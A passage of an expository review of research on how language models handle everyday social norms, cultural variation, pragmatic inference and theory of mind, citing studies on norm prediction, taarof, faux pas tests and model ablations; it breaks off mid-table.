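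Asking whether people would continue if others stopped, and whether they would continue if nobody thought they should, settles many of these cases. People would keep wearing coats either way. Drivers would stop obeying traffic lights if other drivers stopped, but would keep obeying them even without anyone's approval. A social norm depends on people expecting both that others follow it and that others think they should follow it. The answers can vary between groups. Dress codes, for example, are optional on casual Fridays in an office, but a Los Angeles gang may punish a member who wears the wrong clothes.

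In most tests, language models judge how acceptable an act is. These tests leave out what keeps people following the norm. A model that judges acts well in one society may still not know how judgments differ in other societies, or how people treat those who break the rules.

### Predicting what Americans find appropriate

Models are very good at estimating how appropriate Americans usually consider a behaviour in a given situation. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025), 555 Americans rated 555 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Each scenario combined one of 37 behaviours with one of 15 situations, such as laughing at a job interview, and the models estimated its average rating.

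GPT-4.5's estimates were off by 0.68 points on average, closer to the group's averages than the ratings of any of the 555 participants. When the researchers rounded the estimates to whole numbers, as people's ratings had to be, GPT-4.5 still beat 99.6 percent of the participants. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 98.7 percent, GPT-5 97.8 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 96.0 percent.

The comparison favours the models, because they were estimating an average while the people were giving their own views. Someone who knows exactly how others feel about swearing on a bus, but doesn't mind it personally, would count as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate appropriateness are largely reporting a shared standard. *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), by the same research group, removed most of the doubt. It compared six models with 320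 people who also estimated the American norms, and found that the models still did better.

Their largest errors are revealing. These are four of GPT-4.5's worst:

| Scenario | Americans' average | GPT-4.5's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Waving to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | 3.02 |
| Reading in church | 6.43 | 2.73 |
| Kissing at the movies | 4.57 | 7.41 |
| Mumbling at the movies | 4.00 | 1.27 |

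Strimling and colleagues suggest that people took "reading in church" to mean reading hymns or scripture, while the model interpreted it as being absorbed in a book. If so, the model represented the norm correctly but misinterpreted the phrase, which is a failure of pragmatic inference. Different models' errors also tended to be in the same direction, so asking several models would not reliably correct a mistake.

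### Estimating differences between 90 societies

Models do much worse at estimating how norms differ between societies. The best evidence comes from the Global Study of Everyday Norms, introduced in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025). Its 25,422 participants in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios, made from 15 behaviours in 10 situations. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling asked four models to estimate each scenario's average rating in each society, on the survey's scale from −2.5 to 2.5.

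They measured two things for each scenario. The first is how widely the estimates vary between societies, as a percentage of how widely the survey averages vary. The other is the correlation between the estimates and the survey averages, which shows whether the model knows which societies are more accepting. A made-up example with four societies shows that a model can succeed on one measure and fail on the other:

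| | Society A | Society B | Society C | Society D | Spread | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | | |
| Timid model | −0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 50% | 1 |
| Confused model | 0.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 100% | 0 |

The real models failed on both. The last column below gives the average error within a society, in points on the survey's scale.

| Model | Spread | Average correlation | Error within a society |
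|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 | 0.85 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest errors within societies and the lowest correlation across them. This is possible because a model that knows only the judgments most societies share can do fairly well in each country while knowing little about what makes it different. According to *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies*, people everywhere care about avoiding harm, keeping their dignity in formal settings and making sense in context.

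The narrow spread is partly a result of the weak correlation. A forecaster who knows little about how societies differ should keep the estimates close together. If the true spread is 1 and the overall averages match, estimates with spread k and correlation r have an average squared error of

k² − 2kr + 1,

which is lowest when k = r. Giving every society the same estimate produces an error of 1. With the averages in the table, the error is 0.91 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.98 for GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, and 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.6. This calculation is rough, since averages over 150 scenarios conceal a lot of variation and the survey has sampling error of its own. But it suggests that three of the four models were hardly more accurate about cultural differences than someone who assumed there were none. Telling them to exaggerate the differences would make matters worse unless they also learned which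 societies differ.

### Kissing, local languages and the default country

The models were much better at identifying which societies accept kissing and flirting than which accept talking or reading a newspaper. Accuracy was higher for behaviours that survey participants tended to call vulgar, even after Eriksson and colleagues controlled for how much societies differed. They suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour, which gives models more to learn from. This explanation is plausible, but the pattern rests on only 15 behaviours.

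Asking the models in the local language helped a little. In a test with 16 societies and 30 scenarios, it raised the average correlations by 0.04 to 0.12 and removed 22 to 69 percent of the shortfall in spread. But the extra variation did not always match the real differences. Algeria and Saudi Arabia used the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model recovered the difference between them in either English or Arabic.

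Eriksson and colleagues also questioned the models without naming a society. Three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. However, the answers were not especially close to what Americans had said in the survey. By that measure, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th closest of the 90 societies. The models therefore default to their own estimates of American norms, which differ somewhat from Americans' survey answers.

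The survey is an imperfect standard because, on average, 70 percent of a society's participants were students, and the samples weren't nationally representative. But the students' averages were almost identical to those of the full samples, and asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its correlation. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 answered without reasoning first, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest reasoning budget available, so the results may understate how well those three could do with more reasoning.

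### What a national average leaves out

A country's average rating of an act can differ from every individual's rating. If half the population rates the act 0 and the other half rates it 9, the average is 4.5. The American data have the same problem on a smaller scale. Every participant's ratings departed from the average, which is why GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to it than anyone's own ratings. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) likewise found in *Whose Norms?* that people's judgments varied within a culture instead of fitting one fixed national label.

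Bicchieri's definition makes the objection more serious, because an average of opinions can miss a norm. *Diagnosing Norms* reports that in Burkina Faso in 2006, 72.5 percent of women aged 15 to 49 had undergone female genital cutting, but only 11.1 percent of women supported it. In Chad the two figures were close, at 44.9 and 49.4 percent. An opinion survey in Burkina Faso would have found broad disapproval of a practice that families still felt they had to follow. Pluralistic ignorance could explain the gap, but Bicchieri notes that the surveys didn't ask women what they thought others expected.

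A country may also be the wrong group for describing a norm. People care about the expectations of what Bicchieri calls their reference network, which may be a family, a workplace or a village they left long ago. She describes residents of Brazilian favelas who punish theft within their own group but not theft from outsiders. A national figure for how Brazilians judge stealing would not predict either response.

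The objection limits how anyone should use an average, but it doesn't excuse the models' errors, because Eriksson and colleagues asked for averages and the models estimated the differences between them badly. An average is also a reasonable starting point for guessing how an unfamiliar person will react, but it's a mistake to keep relying on it after learning who the person is and whose opinion matters to them.

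### Labelling an act and explaining the rule

Many tests give a model a story and ask whether someone behaved acceptably. NormAd, one of the best-known, has 2,600 stories set in 75 countries, each with an answer of yes, no or neutral and an explanation of the relevant norm. *CURE* (Vo and Koyejo, 2026) used NormAd and three other sets of questions, and asked ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, to explain their answers as well. GPT-5 scored the explanations, and its scores correlated at 0.72 to 0.81 with those of human annotators.

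For NormAd, a score from 0 to 1 measured how much of the reference rule an explanation covered. The models scored between 0.40 and 0.55, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest. Many explanations left out an essential part of the norm or described the behaviour without giving the principle, even when the model had labelled the act correctly.

Vo and Koyejo conclude that tests with labels alone overestimate cultural competence, but their results only partly support this. The low coverage score of 0.55 shows that a correct label is weak evidence that a model knows the rule behind it. However, coverage is not on the same scale as the percentage of correct labels, so it can't show that the percentage is too high. Labels also improved when models had to explain their answers, from 0.67 to 0.74 on the measure that gives rare answers equal weight.

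Knowing the rule behind a norm matters because the rule also applies to cases nobody has listed. *NORMVIZ* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada et al., 2026) gives the example of a plate decorated with four koi, which is an offensive gift at a celebration in Japan because the word for "four" sounds like the word for "death". Someone who knows this can predict that three koi would be fine and that four of something else might not be.

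They tested models on 3,272 pairs of images like these from 16 countries. A model had to classify the behaviour in each image as culturally significant, inappropriate or neutral, and a pair counted only if both answers were correct. Guessing would succeed on about 11 percent of pairs. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, got 25.3 percent, and GPT-5.2 got 22.7 percent. Replacing the images with written descriptions raised these scores to 40.8 and 45.3 percent, so poor vision explains only some of the failures. The labels may explain others. In nearly two thirds of the pairs, the distinction was between "significant" and "neutral", so a model could know that both acts are acceptable and still get the pair wrong.

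Open-ended advice is closer to how people use chatbots. *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* (Kostiuk, Enevoldsen et al., 2026) compared models' advice on 3,023 dilemmas from a Danish radio programme with the advice of its three-person panels. A small model, Mistral Small 3.2, agreed with the panels more than GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Flash did. One of the two measures of agreement falls when a model makes suggestions the panel didn't mention, even sensible ones, so the ranking may partly reward brevity.

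### What happens to people who break norms

If a guest takes the last helping without offering it to anyone, his sister may tell him off, a colleague may gossip about it later, and a stranger will probably do nothing. Metanorms are expectations about who will respond to a norm violation and how. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) tested models on metanorms using 450 scenarios based on everyday situations that people had described on Reddit, such as wearing a brother's underwear.

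In the survey, 871 Americans said what family and close friends, more distant acquaintances, and strangers would and should do about each violation. The options ranged from gossip and confrontation to doing nothing or even praising the person. People expected close family and friends to do nothing 22 percent of the time, acquaintances 38 percent and strangers 60 percent. They expected direct confrontation 35 percent of the time from close family and friends, but only 8 percent from strangers.

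The six models, which included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, predicted too many sanctions. The three smaller open-weight models greatly overestimated gossip among acquaintances. When asked what people should do rather than what they would do, models tended to switch from gossip to verbal confrontation, while people still favoured restraint. However, the three proprietary models and GPT-OSS-20B shifted towards doing nothing when the observer was a stranger.

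Models also underpredicted some gentler reactions, such as shame and guilt. People thought that those close to a violator would often feel these emotions themselves, as a sister might when her brother empties the dish. Shame and guilt made up about 19 percent of the reactions people expected from those close to the violator, but only 4 to 11 percent of those the models predicted. A model that overlooks these emotions will predict that the sister is angry at her brother when she may be apologising for him.

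Rai and colleagues report that predictions became less accurate as social distance increased. They used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of predicted sanctions that people also expected) with recall (the share of expected sanctions that the model predicted):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The models' average F1 score for predicting what observers would do was between 0.7 and 0.8 for close ties, but 0.48 for strangers. Some of this drop would occur even if the models were equally good at predicting both groups, because F1 tends to fall as the predicted event becomes rarer. If sanctions made up 78 percent of responses from close ties and 40 percent of those from strangers, as the figures for doing nothing roughly imply, a program that always predicted a sanction would score 0.88 for close ties and 0.57 for strangers.

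Models with similar F1 scores can also make opposite errors. In predicting strangers' reactions, Claude Opus 4.5 had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.73, while Llama 4 Scout had 0.69 and 0.96. Claude missed more of the reactions that people expected, so it could falsely reassure a user who asked whether strangers would condemn them. Llama more often predicted reactions that people didn't expect, so it could give that user a needless warning.

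The study compared the models with what people expect observers to do, not with what observers do. Rai and colleagues point out that people often overestimate how harshly others enforce norms, so the models may be exaggerating a human error. They suggest that models could have learned this from online writing, which contains more outrage than everyday restraint, or from later training that rewards firm moral judgments. They tested only models that had gone through that later training, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

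## How the three abilities combine in understanding one remark

A listener often needs theory of mind, pragmatic inference and knowledge of norms together to understand a single remark. For example, "some" implies "not all" only if the speaker is in a position to know whether "all" is true, and a host can learn something from a guest's refusal only where manners would have allowed the guest to accept.

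### What the speaker knows

Suppose three letters arrive at Laura's office, where letters almost always have cheques inside. She says over the phone that some of the letters contain cheques. If she has opened all three, at least one of them probably has no cheque, because otherwise she would have said "all". If she has opened only two, she couldn't have said "all" even if both contained cheques, so the listener can't infer anything about the third letter from "some".

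Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013), in *Knowledge and Implicature*, added this to the rational speech act model by having the speaker choose her words according to what she has seen:

S(u | o) ∝ exp(α × E[ln L₀(s | u)])

Here o is what she has observed, and E is the average over the states she still considers possible. As before, L₀ is the literal listener and α is the speaker's rationality. The logarithm of a number close to zero is a very large negative number, so she won't say "all" if there is any chance that it is false.

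Suppose that each letter has a 90 percent chance of containing a cheque. Before Laura speaks, the chance that all three do is 73 percent. In this model, with a rationality of 1, the effect of hearing "some" depends on how many letters she has opened:

| Letters opened | Chance that all three contain cheques, after "some" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 40% |
| 2 | 74% |
| 1 | 81% |

The chance rises to 81 percent in the last row because "some" confirms that the one letter she opened had a cheque in it.

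Goodman and Stuhlmüller then gave stories like this to 50 people, who divided $100 in bets between the possible numbers of cheques. When Laura had opened all three letters, people bet much less on three cheques than on two. When she had opened only one or two letters, they didn't favour two cheques over three. In another experiment, Laura said she had looked at two letters and one had a cheque inside. People bet on one or two cheques in total and mostly ruled out three.

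These results count against theories in which a separate language faculty works out the implicature without using what the listener knows about the speaker. However, the main comparisons exclude participants who doubted the setup. When Laura had opened only two letters, participants still bet an average of $35 that she knew exactly how many cheques there were, perhaps because she could have found out some other way. The stories also state how many letters she has opened, so listeners don't have to discover what she knows before using it.

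### When a refusal is an answer

Norms can change what a remark reveals in the same way, by limiting what else the speaker could have said. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat, 2026) describes the Persian ritual of taarof, in which a guest refuses the first two offers of food and accepts only the third, which is the real one. If the guest follows this rule, only a third refusal means the guest is full, even if the words are the same each time.

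The host has to know the norm and judge whether this guest is following it. That requires some idea of what the guest believes about the norm, since a guest who grew up elsewhere may mean the first refusal.

### Politeness and the meaning of "not bad"

Guests also have to say something about the food. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, model a speaker who wants to be informative but also wants the listener to feel good. In a simplified form, the value of a remark to the speaker is

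utility = φ × ln(listener's belief in the true state) + (1 − φ) × listener's expected pleasure.

The weight φ (phi) runs from 0, for a speaker who cares only about pleasing the listener, to 1, for a speaker who cares only about informing them.

Suppose a host asks a guest about a bad cake, and the guest can call it "bad", "good" or "not bad". A host who takes the remark literally would then put the probability that the cake was good at 0.1, 0.9 or 0.7, respectively. In this example, the host's pleasure equals that probability. If φ is 0.2, the utility of "not bad" is 0.2 × ln 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.32. The table gives the utility of each remark for three guests who differ in how much they value honesty.

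| Remark about a bad cake | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0.2 | φ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bad" | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| "Not bad" | −0.25 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| "Good" | −0.70 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

The best remark is "bad" when φ is 0.5, "not bad" when φ is 0.2 and "good" when φ is 0.1. "Not bad" is best whenever φ is between about 0.15 and 0.35.

To infer from the remark whether the cake was good or bad, the host needs an estimate of how honest guests usually are, which a norm can provide. The next table shows the probability that the cake was bad, for a host who initially thought good and bad equally likely and assumes that the guest's rationality is 1.

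| Remark | Host expects honesty (φ = 0.9) | Host expects kindness (φ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| "Bad" | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| "Not bad" | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| "Good" | 0.16 | 0.43 |

A host who expects kindness learns less from all three remarks. With a rationality of 1, though, the guest often picks a remark that isn't the best one, which makes the difference less clear. With a rationality of 5, the probability that "not bad" means a bad cake is 0.04 when the host expects honesty and 0.66 when the host expects kindness. A kind guest who liked the cake would probably have called it good, so "not bad" suggests that the guest didn't like it. Two hosts from places with different manners could therefore hear the same words, reason equally well and reach opposite conclusions.

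Yoon and colleagues found that people also want to appear both honest and kind, a third goal that the simplified model leaves out. They asked 202 people in the United States what Ann would say about Bob's poem or some other performance, given her true opinion and whether she wanted to be informative, kind or both. When the performance was terrible and Ann wanted to be both, people often chose indirect remarks such as "It wasn't terrible." A model with only the other two goals explained 92 percent of the variation in people's choices, and the full model explained 97 percent. More importantly, only the full model reproduced the strong preference for indirect remarks.

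In the cake example, two goals are enough to produce "not bad" only because the extra word doesn't reduce the speaker's utility. If it reduced utility by as little as 0.15 units, "not bad" would never be the best choice. The goal of looking honest and kind gives speakers another reason to say it. This goal also adds a layer of theory of mind, because the guest now considers what the host will think of the guest's motives.

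The claim that norms set the expected φ is plausible but untested here. Yoon and colleagues suggest that it varies by culture, but the listener in their model starts by treating every value as equally likely. *Bounded Rationality Limits Pragmatic Optimization in Politeness* gives norms a more direct role, with speakers weighing their community's expectations against their own aims. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao found that language models with at least 70 billion parameters reproduced key effects from earlier computational work on politeness. The scenarios were in English, so this result doesn't show whether the models would expect different amounts of honesty in different societies.

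### Faux pas

A faux pas is a remark that the speaker doesn't realise is hurtful or awkward. Recognising one takes all three abilities. According to *How Well Do Large Language Models Perform on Faux Pas Tests?* (2023), children find the faux pas test harder than separate tests of theory of mind or social intelligence.

In one story from the test, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa calls them horrible and says, "I hope you're going to get some new ones." Test-takers must say whether anyone said something they shouldn't have, and whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The expected answer to the second question is no, but readers have to infer this from Lisa's remark, which suggests she thinks the curtains are old, and from the norm against insulting something a friend has just chosen.

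Because of the norm, the insult is evidence about what Lisa knew. Suppose she is equally likely to know or not know that the curtains are new. If she would insult them 20 percent of the time when she thought they were old, but only 2 percent of the time when she knew Jill had just bought them, the insult raises the chance that she didn't know from 50 to 91 percent. Among friends who freely mock each other's taste, the two rates might be the same, and the insult would leave the chance at 50 percent. A model that misjudges the norm will therefore misjudge what Lisa knew. Rai and colleagues found that the open-weight models they tested rated norm violations as more wrong than people did, and a model with that tendency would overestimate the chance that Lisa didn't know.

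GPT-4 scored well below people on this test in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, although it recognised that Jill would be hurt. When asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, it typically replied that the story didn't make this clear. It answered that the speaker knew in only two of the 349 responses the researchers examined.

GPT-4 might have been unable to work out what Lisa knew, or it might have thought of several explanations without finding any of them more likely than the others. It might also have found the right explanation but not committed to it. To test these possibilities, the researchers asked instead whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know. GPT-4 then got every item right, which strongly favours the third possibility.

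But a model could also pass the new version by always answering "didn't know". The researchers therefore wrote six new stories, each in three versions, in which the remark suggested that the speaker didn't know, suggested that the speaker did, or suggested neither. GPT-4's answers changed with the story. It expressed uncertainty in 42 of 90 responses to the neutral versions, compared with 6 when the remark was a faux pas. Meta's Llama 2 70B, which had beaten people on the original test, did not clearly distinguish stories that implied knowledge from neutral ones. It also reported an offensive remark in every story, including those that had none. Its high score on the original test came at least partly from a tendency to answer that the speaker didn't know.

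GPT-4's first answer was not unreasonable, since the story doesn't say what Lisa knew, but it was unhelpful. Someone who asks a friend "Do you think she knew?" wants a best guess, not a reply that nobody can be certain. The researchers suggest that the caution came from training meant to stop the model from making things up, though they didn't test this.

In a later study, *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (2026), Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues told the models to choose the single most likely answer and to take the characters' perspective. GPT-4 scored 92 percent on a longer version of the faux pas test in both English and German, close to the 95 percent that an earlier study found for neurotypical adults. It still used words such as "maybe" in up to 42 percent of its answers, but the researchers counted this hedging separately instead of marking it wrong.

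This result fits the view that GPT-4 had been too cautious, but the two scores aren't directly comparable. Holl-Etten and colleagues asked six scored questions about each story, while the earlier study scored only the question about the speaker's knowledge. Their score also covers only stories that contain a faux pas, so it would not penalise a model that found offence in every story. Their study appeared in 2026, but its data come from November 2023. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5, on other theory of mind stories. They found that models trained to reason coped better with changes in wording, but they didn't include a faux pas test.

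### Taarof

Taarof is a harder test because the right reply depends on a ritual that outsiders often don't know. Gohari Sadr and colleagues wrote 450 scenarios in which the model plays one of the people. In one, a boss in an Iranian office gets up to pour coffee and asks an employee, "Do you want some coffee?" The employee should decline at first. In another, an employee brings a traditional tea to a meeting and offers some to the chief executive, who should accept because refusing could seem disrespectful. A model that has only learned that Iranians refuse offers will fail the second scenario, because the right reply also depends on who is offering, what the offer means and how a refusal would make that person feel.

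The table shows the percentage of appropriate replies. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 8B trained further on Persian text.

| | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8 | 90.9 |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0 | 87.3 |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3 | 81.8 |
| The five models | 34–42 | 76–93 |

When the situation called for taarof, the models did no better than people with no Iranian background. The human figures are rough because each group had only 11 people, who answered 30 scenarios. Both columns matter because about 70 percent of the scenarios call for taarof. A program that always performed it could therefore beat the best overall score, DeepSeek V3's 56.2 percent, while failing in the second column.

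The models had learned more about taarof than these scores suggest. When Gohari Sadr and colleagues translated the scenarios into Persian, DeepSeek V3's score where taarof was expected rose from 36.6 to 68.6 percent, and GPT-4o's rose by 33 points. The English prompts already said that the scene was in Iran, but removing that detail hardly changed the scores of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. In English, these models seem to have made little use of the country, although they had learned at least some of the appropriate replies. SimpleToM found a similar gap between having knowledge and using it.

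A model can also reply appropriately while misunderstanding the norm. In one scenario, a female co-worker offers to share her lunch. GPT-4o declined, as taarof requires, but explained that sharing food would be inappropriate "especially given our genders". The expected refusal doesn't depend on gender, and the scenario doesn't identify the model's character as a man.

Sakhaeirad and colleagues tested whether models can recognise when someone breaks a Persian custom. For each of 81 customs and superstitions, they wrote one scenario in which a person follows it and one in which a person breaks it. Six of the seven small models (7 to 12 billion parameters) accepted far too many violations. Gemma 3 12B accepted 92 percent of the appropriate behaviour but rejected only 31 percent of the violations. Some models approved both of standing up when elders arrive and of staying seated for comfort. Qwen2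 7B accepted 84 percent of the appropriate behaviour and rejected 19 percent of the violations, so its average of 51.5 percent was barely above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

The seven models also averaged 77 percent on factual questions about Persian culture but 55 percent on questions that applied customs to a situation. Sakhaeirad and colleagues conclude that models memorise cultural facts without being able to use them. Their conclusion fits the results on taarof, but the two sets of questions cover different material, so some of the gap could be because the second set is harder. Neither study of Persian customs tested the leading models of 2026, which may do considerably better.

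*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) argues that taarof is too small a part of one culture to measure how well a model fits that culture. That is a good reason not to treat the scores as a general measure of cultural knowledge. But the narrow focus is useful for testing whether a model can combine a norm with the situation and the words, because native speakers largely agree on the right reply.

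### Tracing a bad reply to its cause

If understanding a remark requires three independent judgments, a system that gets each one right 80 percent of the time will get all three right only 51 percent of the time. An error in one ability can also cause errors in another. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) describes models that treat a joke or a claim as a fact about the world. The mistake begins as a failure of pragmatic inference, but it leaves the model wrong about what is true and what the characters know.

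Separate tests don't show which ability is most likely to fail. The average scores of the 18 models that Li and colleagues tested work out at about 50 percent on theory of mind and 48 percent on cultural norms. Norms seem much weaker when the scores are compared with guessing, which the models beat by an average of 161 percent on theory of mind but only 44 percent on norms. However, guessing scores much lower on the theory-of-mind questions.

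A chatbot's reply may not reveal why it misunderstood a remark, either. Suppose a guest refuses a second helping of stew by saying "I couldn't possibly." She is still hungry, but her family's custom is to refuse the first offer, and she thinks the nearly empty dish is all that's left. The host, who has another pot in the kitchen, describes the scene to a chatbot and asks what to do. A chatbot that takes her words literally and one that doesn't know the custom may both advise the host to stop offering. Asking the chatbot what she meant and what her family would expect could help tell these failures apart.

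| What goes wrong | What the system believes | What it tells the host |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | She is probably hungry, is refusing out of courtesy and doesn't know about the other pot | "Mention that there's another pot, and offer again." |
| Theory of mind | She knows about the other pot, because the host does | "Offer again. There's no need to mention the other pot." |
| Pragmatic inference | She is physically unable to eat any more | "She can't eat any more, so clear her plate." |
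| Knowledge of the norm | She is declining politely, and a first refusal is final | "She said no. Asking again would be pushy." |
| Applying the norm too rigidly | Her refusals never mean anything | "Fill her plate, whatever she says." |
| Committing to a conclusion | She is probably hungry, but this isn't certain | "It's unclear whether she wants more." |

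## Whether language models have one social capacity or several

To understand a guest who says "I couldn't possibly", a model needs both theory of mind and pragmatic inference. Under the functional integration hypothesis, it uses largely the same internal mechanisms for both, while under the functional specialisation hypothesis, it uses different mechanisms for each. Polina Tsvilodub and colleagues test these hypotheses in *On Emergent Social World Models* and accept that the truth may lie between them.

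The hypotheses predict different effects from damaging a model. If the two abilities share machinery, disabling the parts that work out where Sally thinks her marble is should also make the model worse at understanding irony and hints. If they don't, its understanding of irony and hints should survive. Test scores are less informative, because a generally capable model may do well at both abilities even if they use separate machinery.

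### Evidence from the human brain

Neuroscientists have asked a similar question about people, mostly using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which shows the brain areas that are active during a task. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2024) uses this research to separate two kinds of skill. Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, such as the need for "are" rather than "is" in "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep." Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language in the world. It includes working out whether someone who says "Water!" is dying of thirst, has spotted a stream or is calling a waiter.

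In people, language ability is separable from other abilities, including social reasoning. A network of brain areas, usually in the left hemisphere, responds when people read or hear sentences but not when they do arithmetic or think about someone's mental state. Some people with severe aphasia, who have lost almost all their language, can still play chess and handle complex social situations. Mahowald and colleagues suggest that a model that used language as people do would also need, or at least benefit from, separate mechanisms for formal and functional competence. Developers could build the separation in, or it could emerge during training.

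This argument is compatible with functional integration. It separates grammar from thought and places both theory of mind and much of pragmatics under thought, so those two could share machinery and still be separate from grammar. Mahowald and colleagues also judged models up to GPT-4 to be uneven at functional tasks. Newer models have made much of that judgment outdated, but the argument about mechanisms doesn't depend on it.

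There is good evidence that people use the brain's theory-of-mind network to interpret speakers. Hauptman, Blank and Fedorenko (2023), in *Non-literal language processing is jointly supported*, combined 74 fMRI experiments with 1,430 participants. Each experiment compared non-literal language, such as metaphor, irony or indirect speech, with a more literal control. Together, the experiments reported 825 peaks of extra activity. Because a given spot in the brain can belong to different networks in different people, Hauptman and colleagues used maps that show how likely each spot is to belong to a particular network. Each map was built from scans of between 198 and 806 people. The peaks fell mainly in the language and theory-of-mind networks, and not in a third network that handles demanding tasks of all kinds.

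The brain's language and theory-of-mind networks appear to be separate. In *Differential Tracking of Linguistic vs. Mental State Content in Naturalistic Stimuli*, 43 people listened to stories or watched silent films in a scanner. The theory-of-mind network closely tracked material about mental states, whether or not it contained words, but only weakly tracked an explanatory text. Shain, Paunov and colleagues (2022) also argue against an overlap in *No evidence of theory of mind reasoning in the human language network*.

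*The Role of the Right Language Network and the Multiple‐Demand Network*, a meta-analysis of 561 imaging studies, found areas that were active both when people understood sentences and when they thought about minds without using words. But it pooled results already averaged across people, and Hauptman and colleagues point out that this method is poor at telling neighbouring networks apart. On balance, people seem to have two networks and use both when they work out what a speaker means.

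### Three kinds of pragmatic skill

Pragmatic inference may not be a single ability either. For *Three distinct components of pragmatic language use*, Sammy Floyd, Olessia Jouravlev and colleagues gave 776 people an eight-hour set of tests and looked for tests on which the same people did well. The tests fell into three clusters:

- Social conventions, which cover indirect requests and irony.
- Intonation. Someone who says "I wanted blue and black socks" and stresses "black" implies that the black ones are missing.
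- Causal reasoning based on knowledge of how the world works.

MIT News' *When it comes to language, context matters* reports that the same clusters appeared in a second group of about 400 people, and that differences in general intelligence did not explain them. An earlier version of the paper, *A tripartite structure of pragmatic language abilities*, describes the names of the clusters as an interpretation made after the fact, so the names are less certain than the clusters.

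According to Nautilus' *The 3 Ways We Read Between the Lines*, the researchers it covers think that understanding social conventions requires reasoning about other people's mental states. If so, theory of mind should have more in common with understanding irony and indirect requests than with causal reasoning. Averaging scores across many pragmatic tests could hide this difference.

Differences between people also link theory of mind to pragmatics more directly. In a reference game, a listener works out which of several objects a speaker means. Mayn found in a dissertation that people's theory of mind and logical reasoning predicted how well they reasoned in these games, but their working memory did not.

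### Scores across 48 models

Tsvilodub and colleagues first gave 22 sets of theory-of-mind questions and 16 sets of pragmatics questions to 48 open models from seven families, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma. The models had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, and none was newer than late 2024. Across models, average scores on the two abilities had a correlation of 0.68, which means that scores on one ability account for about 46% of the variation in scores on the other.

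A third factor could produce this correlation even if the two abilities shared no social mechanism. If each ability correlated at 0.825 with general capability, and the two had nothing else in common, they would correlate with each other at 0.825 × 0.825, or 0.68. Larger models and models with further training after pretraining did better on both kinds of test, so some such factor does affect both. The 48 models are also not independent cases, since many are different sizes or versions of the same model.

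To deal with this problem, Tsvilodub and colleagues compared two ways of predicting a model's pragmatics score. Both used the model's size and type of training. One also used its theory-of-mind score, and the other its scores on two tests of general language ability. The first test measures whether the model can tell which of two sentences is grammatical, and the second whether it can tell if one sentence follows from another. The theory-of-mind score was the better predictor.

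This is evidence that language skill doesn't explain the whole correlation, but the comparison gave the theory-of-mind score an advantage. Mahowald and colleagues note that formal competence has levelled off at a high standard in modern models, and a test on which most models do well can't predict much about their differences. The theory-of-mind score was also an average over 22 sets of questions, which makes it a steadier measure. The comparison did not include an equally broad test of history and arithmetic, which might have predicted pragmatics just as well.

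Tsvilodub and colleagues also predicted that models would be equally accurate on theory of mind and pragmatics tests, after accounting for model size, family and training. They found no credible difference. But two unrelated abilities can have the same average score, and the estimate was imprecise enough to allow a gap of about 15 percentage points in either direction.

### Switching off parts of a model

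Ablation, which means switching off chosen units inside a model to see which abilities suffer, can test for shared machinery more directly. Tsvilodub and colleagues chose the units with a method that neuroscientists use to find the theory-of-mind network in people. It compares activity during stories that require theory of mind with activity during similar stories that don't. GPT-5 wrote 1,400 such items, modelled on material from earlier brain-imaging studies. They came in four sets:

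| Set | Requires theory of mind | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Latent beliefs | Mia moves Tom's keys while he is out. Where will he look first? | A bus now leaves an hour later. What time does the old printed schedule give? |
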